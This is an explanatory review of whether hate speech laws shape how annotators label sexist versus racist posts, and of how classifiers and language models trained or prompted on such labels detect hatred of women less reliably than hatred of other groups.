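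A judge, Lord Bracadale, recommended in 2018 that Scotland add gender to its hate crime laws. Several women's organisations, including Engender, opposed this and wanted a separate offence of misogyny, arguing that a neutral category would treat abuse of women and abuse of men as the same. The Scottish Parliament left sex out of its 2021 hate crime Act but gave ministers the power to add it later. A working group led by the lawyer Helena Kennedy then proposed a law to protect women specifically, but in 2025 the government gave up on passing one before the next election.

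According to the Scottish Government's *Further protections for women and girls*, regulations would add sex to the offence of stirring up hatred and to aggravated offences from 5 April 2027, if the Scottish Parliament agreed. Of 365 consultation responses, 309 supported adding sex to both, though people who answer consultations usually have a strong interest in the subject. The threshold for stirring up racial hatred would stay lower, so racist speech would still be easier to prosecute than sexist speech.

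In England and Wales, the equivalent change depends on a government-commissioned review of public order and hate crime laws by Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor. Walters reports that ministers wanted to see his conclusions before changing the stirring-up offences. Macdonald delivered them on 29 May 2026, and the Free Speech Union's *Major policing reforms delayed until Autumn as Labour changes its leader* (2026) reported in July that the government had postponed the reforms until the autumn.

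As of October 2026, the government of Jersey, which makes its own laws, had left open whether a planned hate crime law should include sex. Kate Wright, who chairs the island's taskforce on violence against women and girls, told the *Jersey Evening Post* that this was "troubling" (Bailey and Innes, 2026, *'Troubling' that inclusion of sex in hate-crime legislation is an open question*). She wanted the law to name hatred of women explicitly, and also to cover public sexual harassment when nobody can prove hatred.

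## Is there evidence that these laws shape the labels?

Hate speech laws could affect labels in three ways. Researchers can ask annotators to apply a statute. They can also borrow a definition from a platform or an earlier paper whose wording goes back to a law. Or annotators can pick up from their country's laws an idea of which groups can be targets of hate speech. Statutes clearly change labels when researchers use them as guides, but none of the datasets that show a gap between racist and sexist language used them that way. The definitions that researchers borrow mostly include sex as a protected characteristic. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether national laws affect what ordinary annotators regard as hate, and the indirect evidence that they do is weak.

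### Annotators who apply a statute

*A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022) turns the EU's 2008 decision on incitement into a decision tree. A post is punishable only if it refers to a group, or to somebody as a member of one; the group is defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin; and the post incites hatred or violence against the group.

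| Post | Refers to a group? | Group on the EU list? | Incites hatred or violence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Burn all Muslims in their mosques!" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Punishable |
| "Burn all women in their homes!" (invented) | Yes | No | Yes | Not punishable |
| A call to shoot left-wingers | Yes | No | Yes | Not punishable |
| A call to castrate gay men and lock them up | Yes | No | Yes | Not punishable |

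The top two rows make the same demand to burn people and differ only in the group targeted. An annotator who thought the post about women equally hateful would still have to label it not punishable. The tree also separates homophobia from racism, whereas Davidson and colleagues found that annotators tended to label both as hate speech, so the EU list can't be the source of the 2017 pattern.

Gendered insults don't affect whether a post counts as an attack on a member of a protected group. One of the paper's examples of such an attack calls somebody a "dirty american b\*tch". The post qualifies because of the word "american", without which it would be an insult to one woman.

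Zufall and colleagues still recorded women as a target. They had first built the tree on section 130 of the German criminal code, which protects "sections of the population" as well as racial and religious groups. *Operationalizing the legal concept of 'Incitement to Hatred' as an NLP task* (Zufall, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which used that version, followed the view that women aren't a section of the population because they are a majority, though it did count employers and judges. The researchers wanted posts about women as negative examples, so that a program could learn where the law's protection stops.

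The Cologne ruling that the offence can protect women came two months later. Judges had already disagreed on this question. According to *Volksverhetzung* (2021), a university case note, a local court had convicted the defendant on six counts before a Bonn court acquitted him. Under the German version of the tree, the Cologne ruling would change a call to burn all women from not punishable to punishable.

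Researchers could make that change by moving women onto the list, because the annotators had already recorded the targets. Few labels would change, since among 1,000 posts one annotator counted 29 about women and the other 26, compared with 159 and 112 about foreigners or migrants. By 2022 the researchers had a better reason to record women as targets, because other legal systems might protect them. EU states must now criminalise online incitement against women by June 2027, so the EU version of the tree will need updating too.

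To see whether people could apply the law consistently, the team asked German prosecutors to judge 156 posts. The team invented the posts because real ones might have obliged the prosecutors to open investigations. The prosecutors agreed closely with one another. Laypeople who read section 130 and decided for themselves agreed very little, but they agreed more when they answered the tree's questions.

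On the full dataset, two laypeople and a lawyer reached kappas of 0.52 to 0.70 for the target group and 0.52 to 0.69 for incitement, but only 0.33 to 0.43 for whether a post was punishable. The drop is probably due in part to how few posts were punishable (about 4%). The laypeople's kappa was 0.14 for whether a post attacked an individual as a member of a group. How the law treats much of the abuse of women depends on that question, even if the law protects women.

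The dataset included 425 tweets that the organisers of GermEval 2019, a German competition on offensive language, had classed as abuse or insult. Only about four of them (0.9%) were punishable under the EU standard. The researchers had also found 80 hateful posts that had featured in court decisions, and only about five of those were punishable.

Using this tree to separate hate speech from offensive language would therefore put about 99% of the abusive GermEval tweets in the offensive class. By definition, no sexist posts would be labelled hate speech, and only a tiny share of racist ones would be.

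### The same tweets under three laws

In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had three people with legal or criminological training judge whether each of 100 hateful English tweets from HatEval was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and UK law. Each person spent about ten hours on the work, including three hours studying the laws.

| Law | Prosecutable according to two or three experts | According to one expert | According to none | Average kappa |
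|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 20 | 32 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 25 | 17 | 58 | 0.42 |
| UK | 19 | 22 | 59 | 0.43 |

Korre and colleagues write that the Italian law overlooks gender and so didn't cover most of the tweets, which might be punishable in Greece or the UK. Their totals don't support this. The number of tweets that at least two experts considered prosecutable was highest under Italian law, and the number that no expert considered prosecutable was almost the same for Italy as for the UK. The main British offences of stirring up hatred also leave out sex.

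The experts may still have rejected nearly every tweet about women under Italian law and accepted enough tweets about immigrants to offset this in the totals. Korre and colleagues don't split the totals by target, so they can't show whether this happened. Counting the two topics separately would test how leaving sex out of a statute affects labels.

The experts disagreed mainly about incitement to violence, because they often couldn't tell from a short tweet whether it might incite anyone. Two thought "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall" did not necessarily have a racial motive, while the third considered it in the context of US–Mexico border politics and called it prosecutable. In HatEval, fewer of the hateful English tweets about women were aggressive than of those about immigrants, so a law with a violence threshold could produce a gap in the labels even if it named both groups.

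### Statutes that name sex, and laws against insult

Other researchers have used laws that cover women. *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo et al., 2023) uses 11 definitions: two offences from Canada's Criminal Code, four provincial or territorial human rights codes, and the policies of Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Meta and TikTok. Legal experts labelled a post as a violation if it violated any one of them. Canada's criminal offences have covered sex since 2014, so the experts had no reason to exclude attacks on women as falling outside the protected groups.

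Fišer, Erjavec and Ljubešić built a dataset of Slovene posts in 2017 for which annotators interpreted the legal definition themselves and recorded the type and target of the abuse. Slovenia's criminal code names gender as well as race and religion, so these labels could show whether annotators treat racist and sexist posts differently even when the law covers both. Korre and colleagues report that the dataset isn't public because of privacy rules.

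Language models could label the same posts under many different laws, but so far they haven't applied laws reliably. Korre and colleagues asked two models from 2024, Qwen2 and Llama 3, to place each tweet on a four-point scale from not prosecutable to prosecutable. When the models were given no labelled examples, adding the text of the law reduced the average error in three of six comparisons and increased it in the other three. With the law, they were off by 1.07 to 1.94 points on average. Labelling every tweet not prosecutable would have given an average error of only 0.68 to 0.76 points.

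Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) varied how much legal knowledge they gave models before asking whether posts fell under section 130. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) cites this and other work in concluding that current systems only partly meet the law's thresholds. Its own experiments concern sections 185 to 187 of the German code, on insult and defamation. These sections protect a person's honour and don't depend on a list of groups, so a man who publicly calls a woman a "b\*tch" may be committing a crime without inciting hatred of women.

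Korre's experts similarly noted that some tweets might lead to a case for insult or defamation but not for hate speech. A German lawyer could therefore treat an insult to one woman as the lesser offence, much as the 2017 annotators did, without thinking that sexism matters less than racism.

### How legal definitions reach datasets

Most researchers never give annotators a statute, but they may borrow a definition that somebody else took from one. The EU's 2008 list spread this way in 2016, when the European Commission agreed a code of conduct with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube that defined illegal hate speech by the 2008 decision (Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui, 2023, *False Hopes in Automated Abuse Detection*). If platforms copied that list into their own rules, and researchers copied those rules, sex could have been left out of the datasets without anyone deciding to exclude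 it.

Luo and colleagues note, however, that most of the companies have more comprehensive standards than the code required, and Twitter's policy protects gender. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) reports that ElSherief and colleagues defined hate speech in line with Facebook's and Twitter's guidelines for a 2018 dataset of 27,330 tweets. A definition borrowed from the platforms would include gender. A 2018 EU directive also requires video platforms to act against incitement on a longer list of grounds, including sex.

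Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui argue that hate speech detectors are typically based on legal definitions, and that these definitions reflect the interests of the powerful people who wrote them. They don't test this against any datasets. The laws they name are the UK's Equality Act, South Africa's equality legislation and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These all deal with discrimination or rights in general, and all cover sex, so definitions based on them should cover women.

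Some definitions of hate speech come from a legal source. *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) uses one that the American law professor John Nockleby wrote in 2000 for an encyclopedia of the US Constitution. It covers communication that disparages a group for a characteristic such as race, colour, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, nationality or religion. The US has no general hate speech offence, so Nockleby didn't have to follow a statute's list of characteristics.

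Davidson and colleagues say their 2017 definition also drew on hate speech laws in the UK, Canada and France, and on the rules of Facebook and Twitter, which they describe as covering gender. By 2017 the French and Canadian laws listed sex too. But the definition itself lists no group characteristics, so *DefVerify* (2024) had to leave them blank when it broke the definition into parts to check whether models followed it.

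Davidson and colleagues also rejected the threshold that many criminal laws use. They wrote that counting only threats and incitement to violence would exclude "a large proportion of hate speech". They gave the annotators their broader definition, so if the annotators reserved the label for extreme posts, they were applying a stricter standard than the one they were given.

More recent definitions usually name sex or gender. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the definitions used by OpenAI, Meta's safety model Llama Guard 3 and the AEGIS safety dataset, and all three list sex or gender alongside race and religion. These definitions give a model that labels posts no basis for treating hatred of women as a lesser category.

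One survey definition resembles a statute that leaves out sex. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* told participants that hate speech is based on "protected attributes such as race, religion, sexual orientation, etc." The stirring-up offences in England and Wales cover the same three grounds. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since anyone listing three typical examples could easily choose these, and "etc." leaves room for sex. But participants were also given a gendered insult as the example of merely offensive language. Together, the definition and the example would push them towards labelling racist language as hate speech and sexist language as merely offensive.

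Legal thresholds may have influenced datasets more than legal lists have. Toraman and colleagues reserved "hate" mainly for threats and incitement, much as many criminal laws do, and their data show a gap between racist and sexist language. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed a crowd worker who had learned from earlier tasks that "true hate speech" involved calls to violence. Neither case proves that the idea came from a law, since writers of labeling guides could arrive at it because threats are the worst kind of abuse.

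### Do annotators absorb the law's list?

Laws might also affect annotators who have never read one. People could learn from school lessons, public campaigns and news reports about prosecutions that hate speech means attacks on races and religions. If so, annotators in countries whose hate speech laws name sex should label racist and sexist posts more alike than annotators elsewhere do, when both groups label the same posts under the same instructions.

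The United States, where the 2017 annotators lived, is a poor fit for this theory. It has no general hate speech offence, and so no legal list of protected characteristics for annotators to absorb from one, and its federal hate crime law has covered gender since 2009. Yet in the ten-country experiment by Theocharis and colleagues, the gap between ethnicity and gender was about 12 points among Americans, compared with roughly four across the other nine countries. A gap can therefore exist without a law that leaves out sex, though such a law could still widen it.

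South Africa fits the theory better. Its constitution denies free speech protection to hatred based on gender, as well as race, ethnicity and religion. South Africans were the most likely to support removing the post about gender, at 83.7%. Fewer than 4% would have left it alone, compared with 18.1% of Americans. But South Africans were also among the most willing to remove the other versions, so their answers don't show that the law narrowed the gap between targets. Brazilians strongly supported removal too, although Brazil's 1989 law against racism doesn't list sex.

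Theocharis and colleagues looked at whether people's views follow their country's legal tradition by comparing countries that put free speech first with countries that put dignity first. Americans and Swedes, who have unusually strong protections for speech, were the least willing to remove posts. In all ten countries, though, people who cared more about preventing harm than about free speech were more willing to remove posts. The difference between people near the two ends of that scale ranged from 11 points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States. Legal tradition may be related to how strict people are in general, but that doesn't explain why they would be stricter about one target than another.

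Sorting the ten countries by whether their laws name sex would be an easy next step, but it could detect only large effects. Each country had about 1,350 participants, or roughly 450 for each version of the post. If about 72% of them wanted removal, sampling error alone would leave a country's gap uncertain by about six points either way, and the difference between two countries' gaps uncertain by about eight. A comparison of, say, Britain with France could not reliably detect the effect of a law that reduced the gap from six points to three. The countries also differ in religion, politics and the history of their women's movements.

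Existing datasets in different languages are even less suitable, because their posts differ as well as their annotators. Toraman and colleagues had the same pool of students label an English and a Turkish collection, and the gap between race and gender was 12 points in English and 21 in Turkish. The law can't explain this difference, since the students lived under the same laws while labelling both. If the datasets had come from two countries, a researcher might easily have attributed the difference to their laws.

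Annotators may also know little about the law. The laypeople in the German feasibility study had the text of section 130 in front of them and still agreed very little about what it punished. Korre's experts, who had studied the statutes for hours, often disagreed when applying the same law to the same tweet. People can pick up a general idea of which groups need protection without knowing the details, but these results make it less likely that a law's exact list of groups, including whether it names sex, affects ordinary labelling.

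### What a direct test would look like

Planned changes in the law offer a better test than a comparison of countries as they stand. Scotland intends to add sex to its offence of stirring up hatred in April 2027, while England and Wales are still waiting for a decision. Researchers could show people in both places invented posts with identical wording that attack women, Muslims or Black people, and ask them to choose between "hate speech", "offensive but not hate speech" and "neither". They would repeat this with new participants after the Scottish change and calculate:

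effect of the law = (Scottish gap after − Scottish gap before) − (English gap after − English gap before)

Subtracting the English change removes the effects of events that influenced both places, such as a widely reported murder or a campaign against online misogyny. If the gap fell from six points to two in Scotland and from six to five in England, the law's estimated effect would be a three-point reduction.

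Such a study would need roughly 48,000 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, assuming that about 60% of people choose "hate speech" and that the study compares only two target groups. That is about 2,400 people judging 20 posts each, and probably more if each person's answers tended to resemble one another. Detecting a three-point effect would take nearly three times as many judgements. The researchers would also have to start before April 2027, because they could not measure the earlier gap afterwards.

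An experiment within one country would be cheaper. Researchers could truthfully tell a random half of the participants that the law on stirring up hatred doesn't cover sex, then have everyone label the same posts. A wider gap between the labels for racist and sexist posts in the informed group would show that knowing about the law can change labels. To find out how many annotators already know what the law covers, the researchers should ask the uninformed participants at the end which groups they think it protects. If most of them think it covers women, the omission of sex can hardly explain why they call sexism merely offensive.

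## Do models trained on these labels repeat the gap?

A model trained on the 2017 tweets repeats the gap. In a test published in 2021, the model made more than twice as many mistakes on sentences about women as on the same sentences about other groups. Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes, but several still miss hatred of women more often. It is harder to tell whether lenient labels cause this.

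### How labels become predictions

A classifier learns to predict the label that annotators would have chosen. During training, software takes the model's estimate p of the probability that a post is hate speech and compares it with the label y, which is 1 for hate speech and 0 for everything else. It then adjusts the model to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −w·y·log(p) − (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

Researchers often set the weight w above 1, because hate speech is rare and the model could otherwise do well by never predicting it. If the model can't tell certain posts apart, and annotators labelled a share r of them hate speech, the penalty is lowest when

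p = w·r / (w·r + 1 − r)

Annotators labelled about 5.8% of the 2017 tweets hate speech, so weighting those posts about 16 times as heavily makes the two classes count equally. The model then flags a type of post (p above 0.5) whenever annotators labelled more than 5.8% of such posts hate speech.

The invented annotators who judged every attack by one standard labelled 1.6% of the tweets with gendered insults as hate speech, and 25.3% of those with racial or homophobic slurs. A model that looked only at the type of word would give the first group a hate speech probability of about 0.21 and the second about 0.85. It would flag every tweet with a slur and none with a gendered insult, even though the annotators were fair.

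Real models also use the rest of the sentence, so they needn't be this crude, but they learn from the same labels. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem. Nandini and Schmid (2023), in *Explaining Hate Speech Classification with Model-Agnostic Methods*, trained BERT, a widely used language model from Google, on equal numbers of tweets from the three 2017 classes. At best it matched the annotators' label 82.6% of the time. If annotators wrongly labelled a sexist tweet offensive, a model that repeats their mistake is scored as correct.

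### The same sentences about seven groups

*HateCheck* avoided this by using test sentences written for the study. It filled templates such as "I hate [group]" with the names of seven groups, which gave the same 421 sentences for each group, with only the name changed. Ten trained annotators checked the sentences, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.93.

The researchers then trained one copy of BERT on the 2017 labels and another on those of Founta and colleagues. They merged every label other than hate speech into a single "non-hateful" class, so a tweet demeaning women that annotators had labelled offensive ended up in the same class as a harmless one. They also tested two commercial tools, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

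| Group named | BERT, 2017 labels | BERT, Founta's labels | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

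The model trained on the 2017 labels was wrong on 65.1% of the sentences about women, about 2.25 times its average error rate of 28.9% for the other six groups.

These are overall error rates, which combine missed hatred with false alarms, but the model must have missed more hatred of women than of any other group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports that 325 of the 421 templates are hateful and 96 are not. The model got 147 sentences about women right, so even if all of those were hateful, it found at most 45% of the hateful sentences about women. For trans people, its next-worst group, it got 291 right. Even if those included all 96 harmless sentences, it found at least 60% of the hateful ones.

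The model's weakness can't come only from ambiguous words, because the test sentences name "women" and contain no gendered insult. A model that had only learned to ignore "b\*tch" should still have classified "I hate women" correctly.

The two BERT models did treat gendered insults as harmless, though. *HateCheck* includes 15 sentences in which a speaker uses "b\*tch" in a reclaimed, friendly way. The model trained on the 2017 labels classed all 15 as non-hateful, and the one trained on Founta's labels did so for 14. Both flagged nearly every reclaimed use of "f\*g" and "f\*ggot". They may have classed the "b\*tch" sentences correctly only because they hardly ever flagged the word.

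Perspective's even results show that a detector can protect women as well as it protects other groups. SiftNinja's results are also fairly even, but only because it missed nearly all the hateful sentences. A program that called every sentence harmless would have scored 22.8%.

### Lenient labels or scarce examples?

The gap for women would look the same if the 2017 annotators had been fair but had seen few tweets that openly expressed hatred of women. The dataset contained only 1,430 hate speech tweets, so it may have included too few attacks on women for BERT to learn to recognize them.

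Results for disabled people make scarcity a more plausible explanation. The model trained on Founta's labels was right on only 37.1% of the sentences about them, worse than for women, while the model trained on the 2017 labels scored 71.0%. Both started from the same version of BERT, so the training tweets or their labels must explain most of the difference. *HateCheck* draws much the same conclusion, but notes that its test offers only indirect evidence of why a model fails. *HateBench* (2025) found that some training datasets contain no hate speech about refugees at all, an extreme case of scarcity.

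Training on a few hundred relevant examples can help a model detect misogyny, as Gajewska found with a Polish dataset. She first trained BERT on general harmful posts from the Polish site Wykop.pl. It scored an F1 of 0.875 on other posts from that site but only 0.568 on Facebook comments labelled for misogyny and gender stereotyping. (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.) When trained on 693 of the Facebook comments instead, it scored 0.753.

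This doesn't separate the two explanations, because the Facebook comments both provided more examples and were labelled by someone looking for misogyny. The sites and topics also differed, and the test set had only 174 comments. But it does show that BERT can learn to recognise misogyny quite well, so the poor result for women in 2021 probably wasn't due to a limit of the model.

### Later detectors

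In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024), Jin, Wanner and Koya ran five newer or updated detectors on 333 of the *HateCheck* templates. For each template, they compared each group's score with the median for the seven groups, then averaged the differences. On average, all five detectors gave sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims higher hatefulness scores than the same sentences about women and disabled people.

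*GPT-HateCheck* (2024) tests detectors on more natural sentences about the same groups, written by GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of hateful sentences that each detector caught.

| Group | ToxDect-roberta | HateBERT | Perspective | Llama Guard 3, small | Llama Guard 3, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25% | 59% | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| Disabled people | 23% | 61% | 55% | 76% | 93% |
| Immigrants | 36% | 76% | 58% | 81% | 79% |
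| Trans people | 35% | 78% | 85% | 83% | 95% |
| Gay people | 81% | 87% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Muslims | 97% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Black people | 96% | 86% | 97% | 94% | 98% |

Every detector caught less hatred of women than of Black people, Muslims or gay people. The difference between women and Black people ranged from 15 points for the two versions of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety model, to 71 points for ToxDect-roberta. ToxDect-roberta was trained on Founta's dataset, partly with corrected labels, and was designed to be less biased about identity words and dialect. Jin and colleagues suspect that the dataset has too few examples about the groups the model misses.

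The sentences in this dataset aren't matched across groups, so some of the difference may come from what GPT-3.5 wrote about each group. The hateful sentences about women were the least cold of the seven sets but tied for the highest score for portraying their targets as incompetent. Perspective performed worst on sentences that were mild on both measures.

When Perspective flagged a sentence about women, it was right 98% of the time, compared with 84% for Black people. Jin and colleagues corrected each score by the group's average bias in the matched test. Perspective then caught 78% of the hatred of women instead of 62%, and 95% of its flags for women were still right. For Black people, the share of hatred it caught fell from 97% to 84%. Much of the gap came from using a single cut-off on scores that ran low for women and high for Black people. The correction hardly changed Llama Guard's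 results, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1.

### Moderation services that do best on women

A large audit of commercial services seems to contradict all this. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and to Perspective. They report that content about women was consistently moderated most accurately. Their figures support this on average, with a score of about 81% for women and about 75% for Black people, Muslims and Jews across the five services and three of the datasets. OpenAI's service was an exception. Women scored lowest of the eight groups on one dataset and below Black people, Muslims and Jews on another.

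The score is an AUC, which measures how reliably a service ranks hateful posts above harmless ones. Half the posts used to calculate each group's AUC were about that group, and the rest were a random sample. A service gets 100% if it ranks every hateful post above every harmless one, even if it gives most of the hateful ones scores too low to trigger removal. A high AUC can therefore hide the weakness that Jin and colleagues found in Perspective.

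False alarms also lower detectors' performance scores for other groups. When Hartmann and colleagues replaced a word such as "straight" with "gay", or "white" with "black", in otherwise identical sentences, most services gave the new version a higher hate score. The increase was largest for words about LGBTQIA+ people and small for words about women. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. One text that detectors flagged began "Gay people are awesome".

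The findings from the audit and the matched sentences can both be right. The word "women" adds little to a detector's score, so detectors make fewer false alarms about women but also miss more hatred of them. The audit also relied on existing human labels, so it would not have penalized a service for sharing annotators' leniency about sexism.

Detectors don't always do worst on texts about women. In *PersonaHate* (2026), Llama Guard 3 did worst on texts about straight people (F1 of 63.5%) and was also weak on texts about men (73.8%). It scored 89.6% for religion and 83.4% for race.

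### Large language models

Large language models can label posts from written instructions without training on a hate speech dataset. In September 2026, Wang and Song gave all 421 templates to four current models from Chinese companies. Each model scored above 95% on *HateCheck* overall. For each hateful template, Wang and Song compared the error on the sentence about women with the average error on the same sentence about the other six groups.

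| Model | Extra share of hateful sentences missed when they named women |
|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Close to zero |

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or about 10%, but only 1% to 2% of the same sentences about other groups. The 2021 BERT model missed at least 55% of the hateful sentences about women. Models have improved much since then, but some still perform differently across groups, which MiniMax's results show is avoidable.

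Wang and Song also asked each model to explain its labels. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as non-hateful, explaining that it expressed personal dislike of one individual. It labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught another version in 30 templates, 22 of which followed this pattern.

A human annotator might reasonably call "Women like you" merely offensive because it arguably insults one woman, but "trans people like you" is just as personal. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which doesn't single anyone out. A model's stated reasons may not describe how it produced a label, so they are weaker evidence than the labels.

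Adding *HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't reliably narrow the gap. The gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but chance could explain both changes. The definition also made Hy4 worse at recognising hatred of immigrants, who aren't on its list. The extra share Hy4 missed rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations noted that the definition doesn't mention immigrants. With these models, a definition may do little for the groups it names and can reduce hate speech labels for those it leaves out.

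Wang and Song saw only the models' answers, so they can't trace the gap to any set of human labels. They also didn't test Western models, but the 2024 results for Perspective and Llama Guard suggest that the problem isn't limited to Chinese ones.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight smaller models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families on posts about ten groups. The average AUC was lowest for posts about women, at 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, but the scores for Black people (0.58) and Muslims (0.59) were so close that the order means little. The highest was 0.69, for posts about LGBTQ+ people.

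At the usual cut-off, the eight models detected an average of 54% of the hatred of women, 53% of the hatred of Muslims, 62% of the hatred of Black people and 79% of the hatred of LGBTQ+ people. The posts weren't matched across groups, and the smallest model did little better than guessing. The results are some evidence that models miss sexism more often than racism, but no evidence that they miss it more often than hostility to Muslims.

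### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of crowd workers to label data, so a model's errors can end up in the next dataset. If Hy4 labelled 1,000 hateful posts about women and 1,000 about Black people, and its error rates matched those on *HateCheck*, it would miss about 100 of the posts about women and about 15 of those about Black people. A detector trained on those labels could then learn the same gap, even though no person had labelled the posts.

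On the *HateCheck* sentences, people did better than Hy4. At least four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the original sentences, so they can't have been noticeably more lenient on the ones naming women. But these annotators were trained and could choose only "hateful" or "non-hateful". The 2017 crowd workers could also choose "offensive". No study appears to have given both people and language models that option on matched racist and sexist posts.

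Comparisons on real posts are patchier. *SubData* (2024) asked three models to label hate speech while playing people with left-wing or right-wing views. They generally caught the largest share when the target was Black people. They also caught more when playing left-wing people, whichever group was targeted. The choice of model made a much bigger difference. Llama caught 49% on average, Mistral 36% and Qwen 20%. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that human annotators were uneven too, with particular sensitivity to offences based on disability and sexual orientation.

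In *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification*, Yang (2024) trained a simple classifier on top of a language model, using the human labels from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The classifier agreed with people 94% of the time. Yang reread a sample of the disagreements and sided with the classifier in 70% of them, though one person's rereading is a weak standard of truth. The classifier also missed short, obvious posts that combined a slur for Black people with swearing. Yang looked closely only at racism, so the result doesn't show whether models or people are better at recognising sexism.

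Gajewska's Polish corpus has the opposite limitation, covering misogyny but not racism. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 labelled it, and an expert settled their disagreements. In the separate check on 100 comments, GPT gave the same label as the expert on 79 and Grok on 73. GPT's kappa of 0.60 was fairly close to the 0.68 among trained annotators who used the psychology-based misogyny guide on posts with a similar share of misogyny. With only 100 comments, GPT's true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 87%.

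Gajewska also reports that GPT agreed very closely with the corpus's final labels, but this is not an independent check because GPT helped to produce them. If GPT disagreed with the expert on 21% of all the comments, about 180 of its labels would differ from the expert's, and the expert could have corrected only those where Grok disagreed with GPT.

Two models can easily make the same mistake. Wang and Song found that all four of their models were wrong on the same 26 *HateCheck* sentences. They calculated that independent errors would have produced about three such cases. In 24 of the 26, the models labelled abuse of an individual or an unprotected group, such as "You are human garbage," as hate speech. Agreement between models is therefore a poor sign that a label is right, and if an expert reviews only the sentences on which models disagree, the dataset will keep the errors they share.
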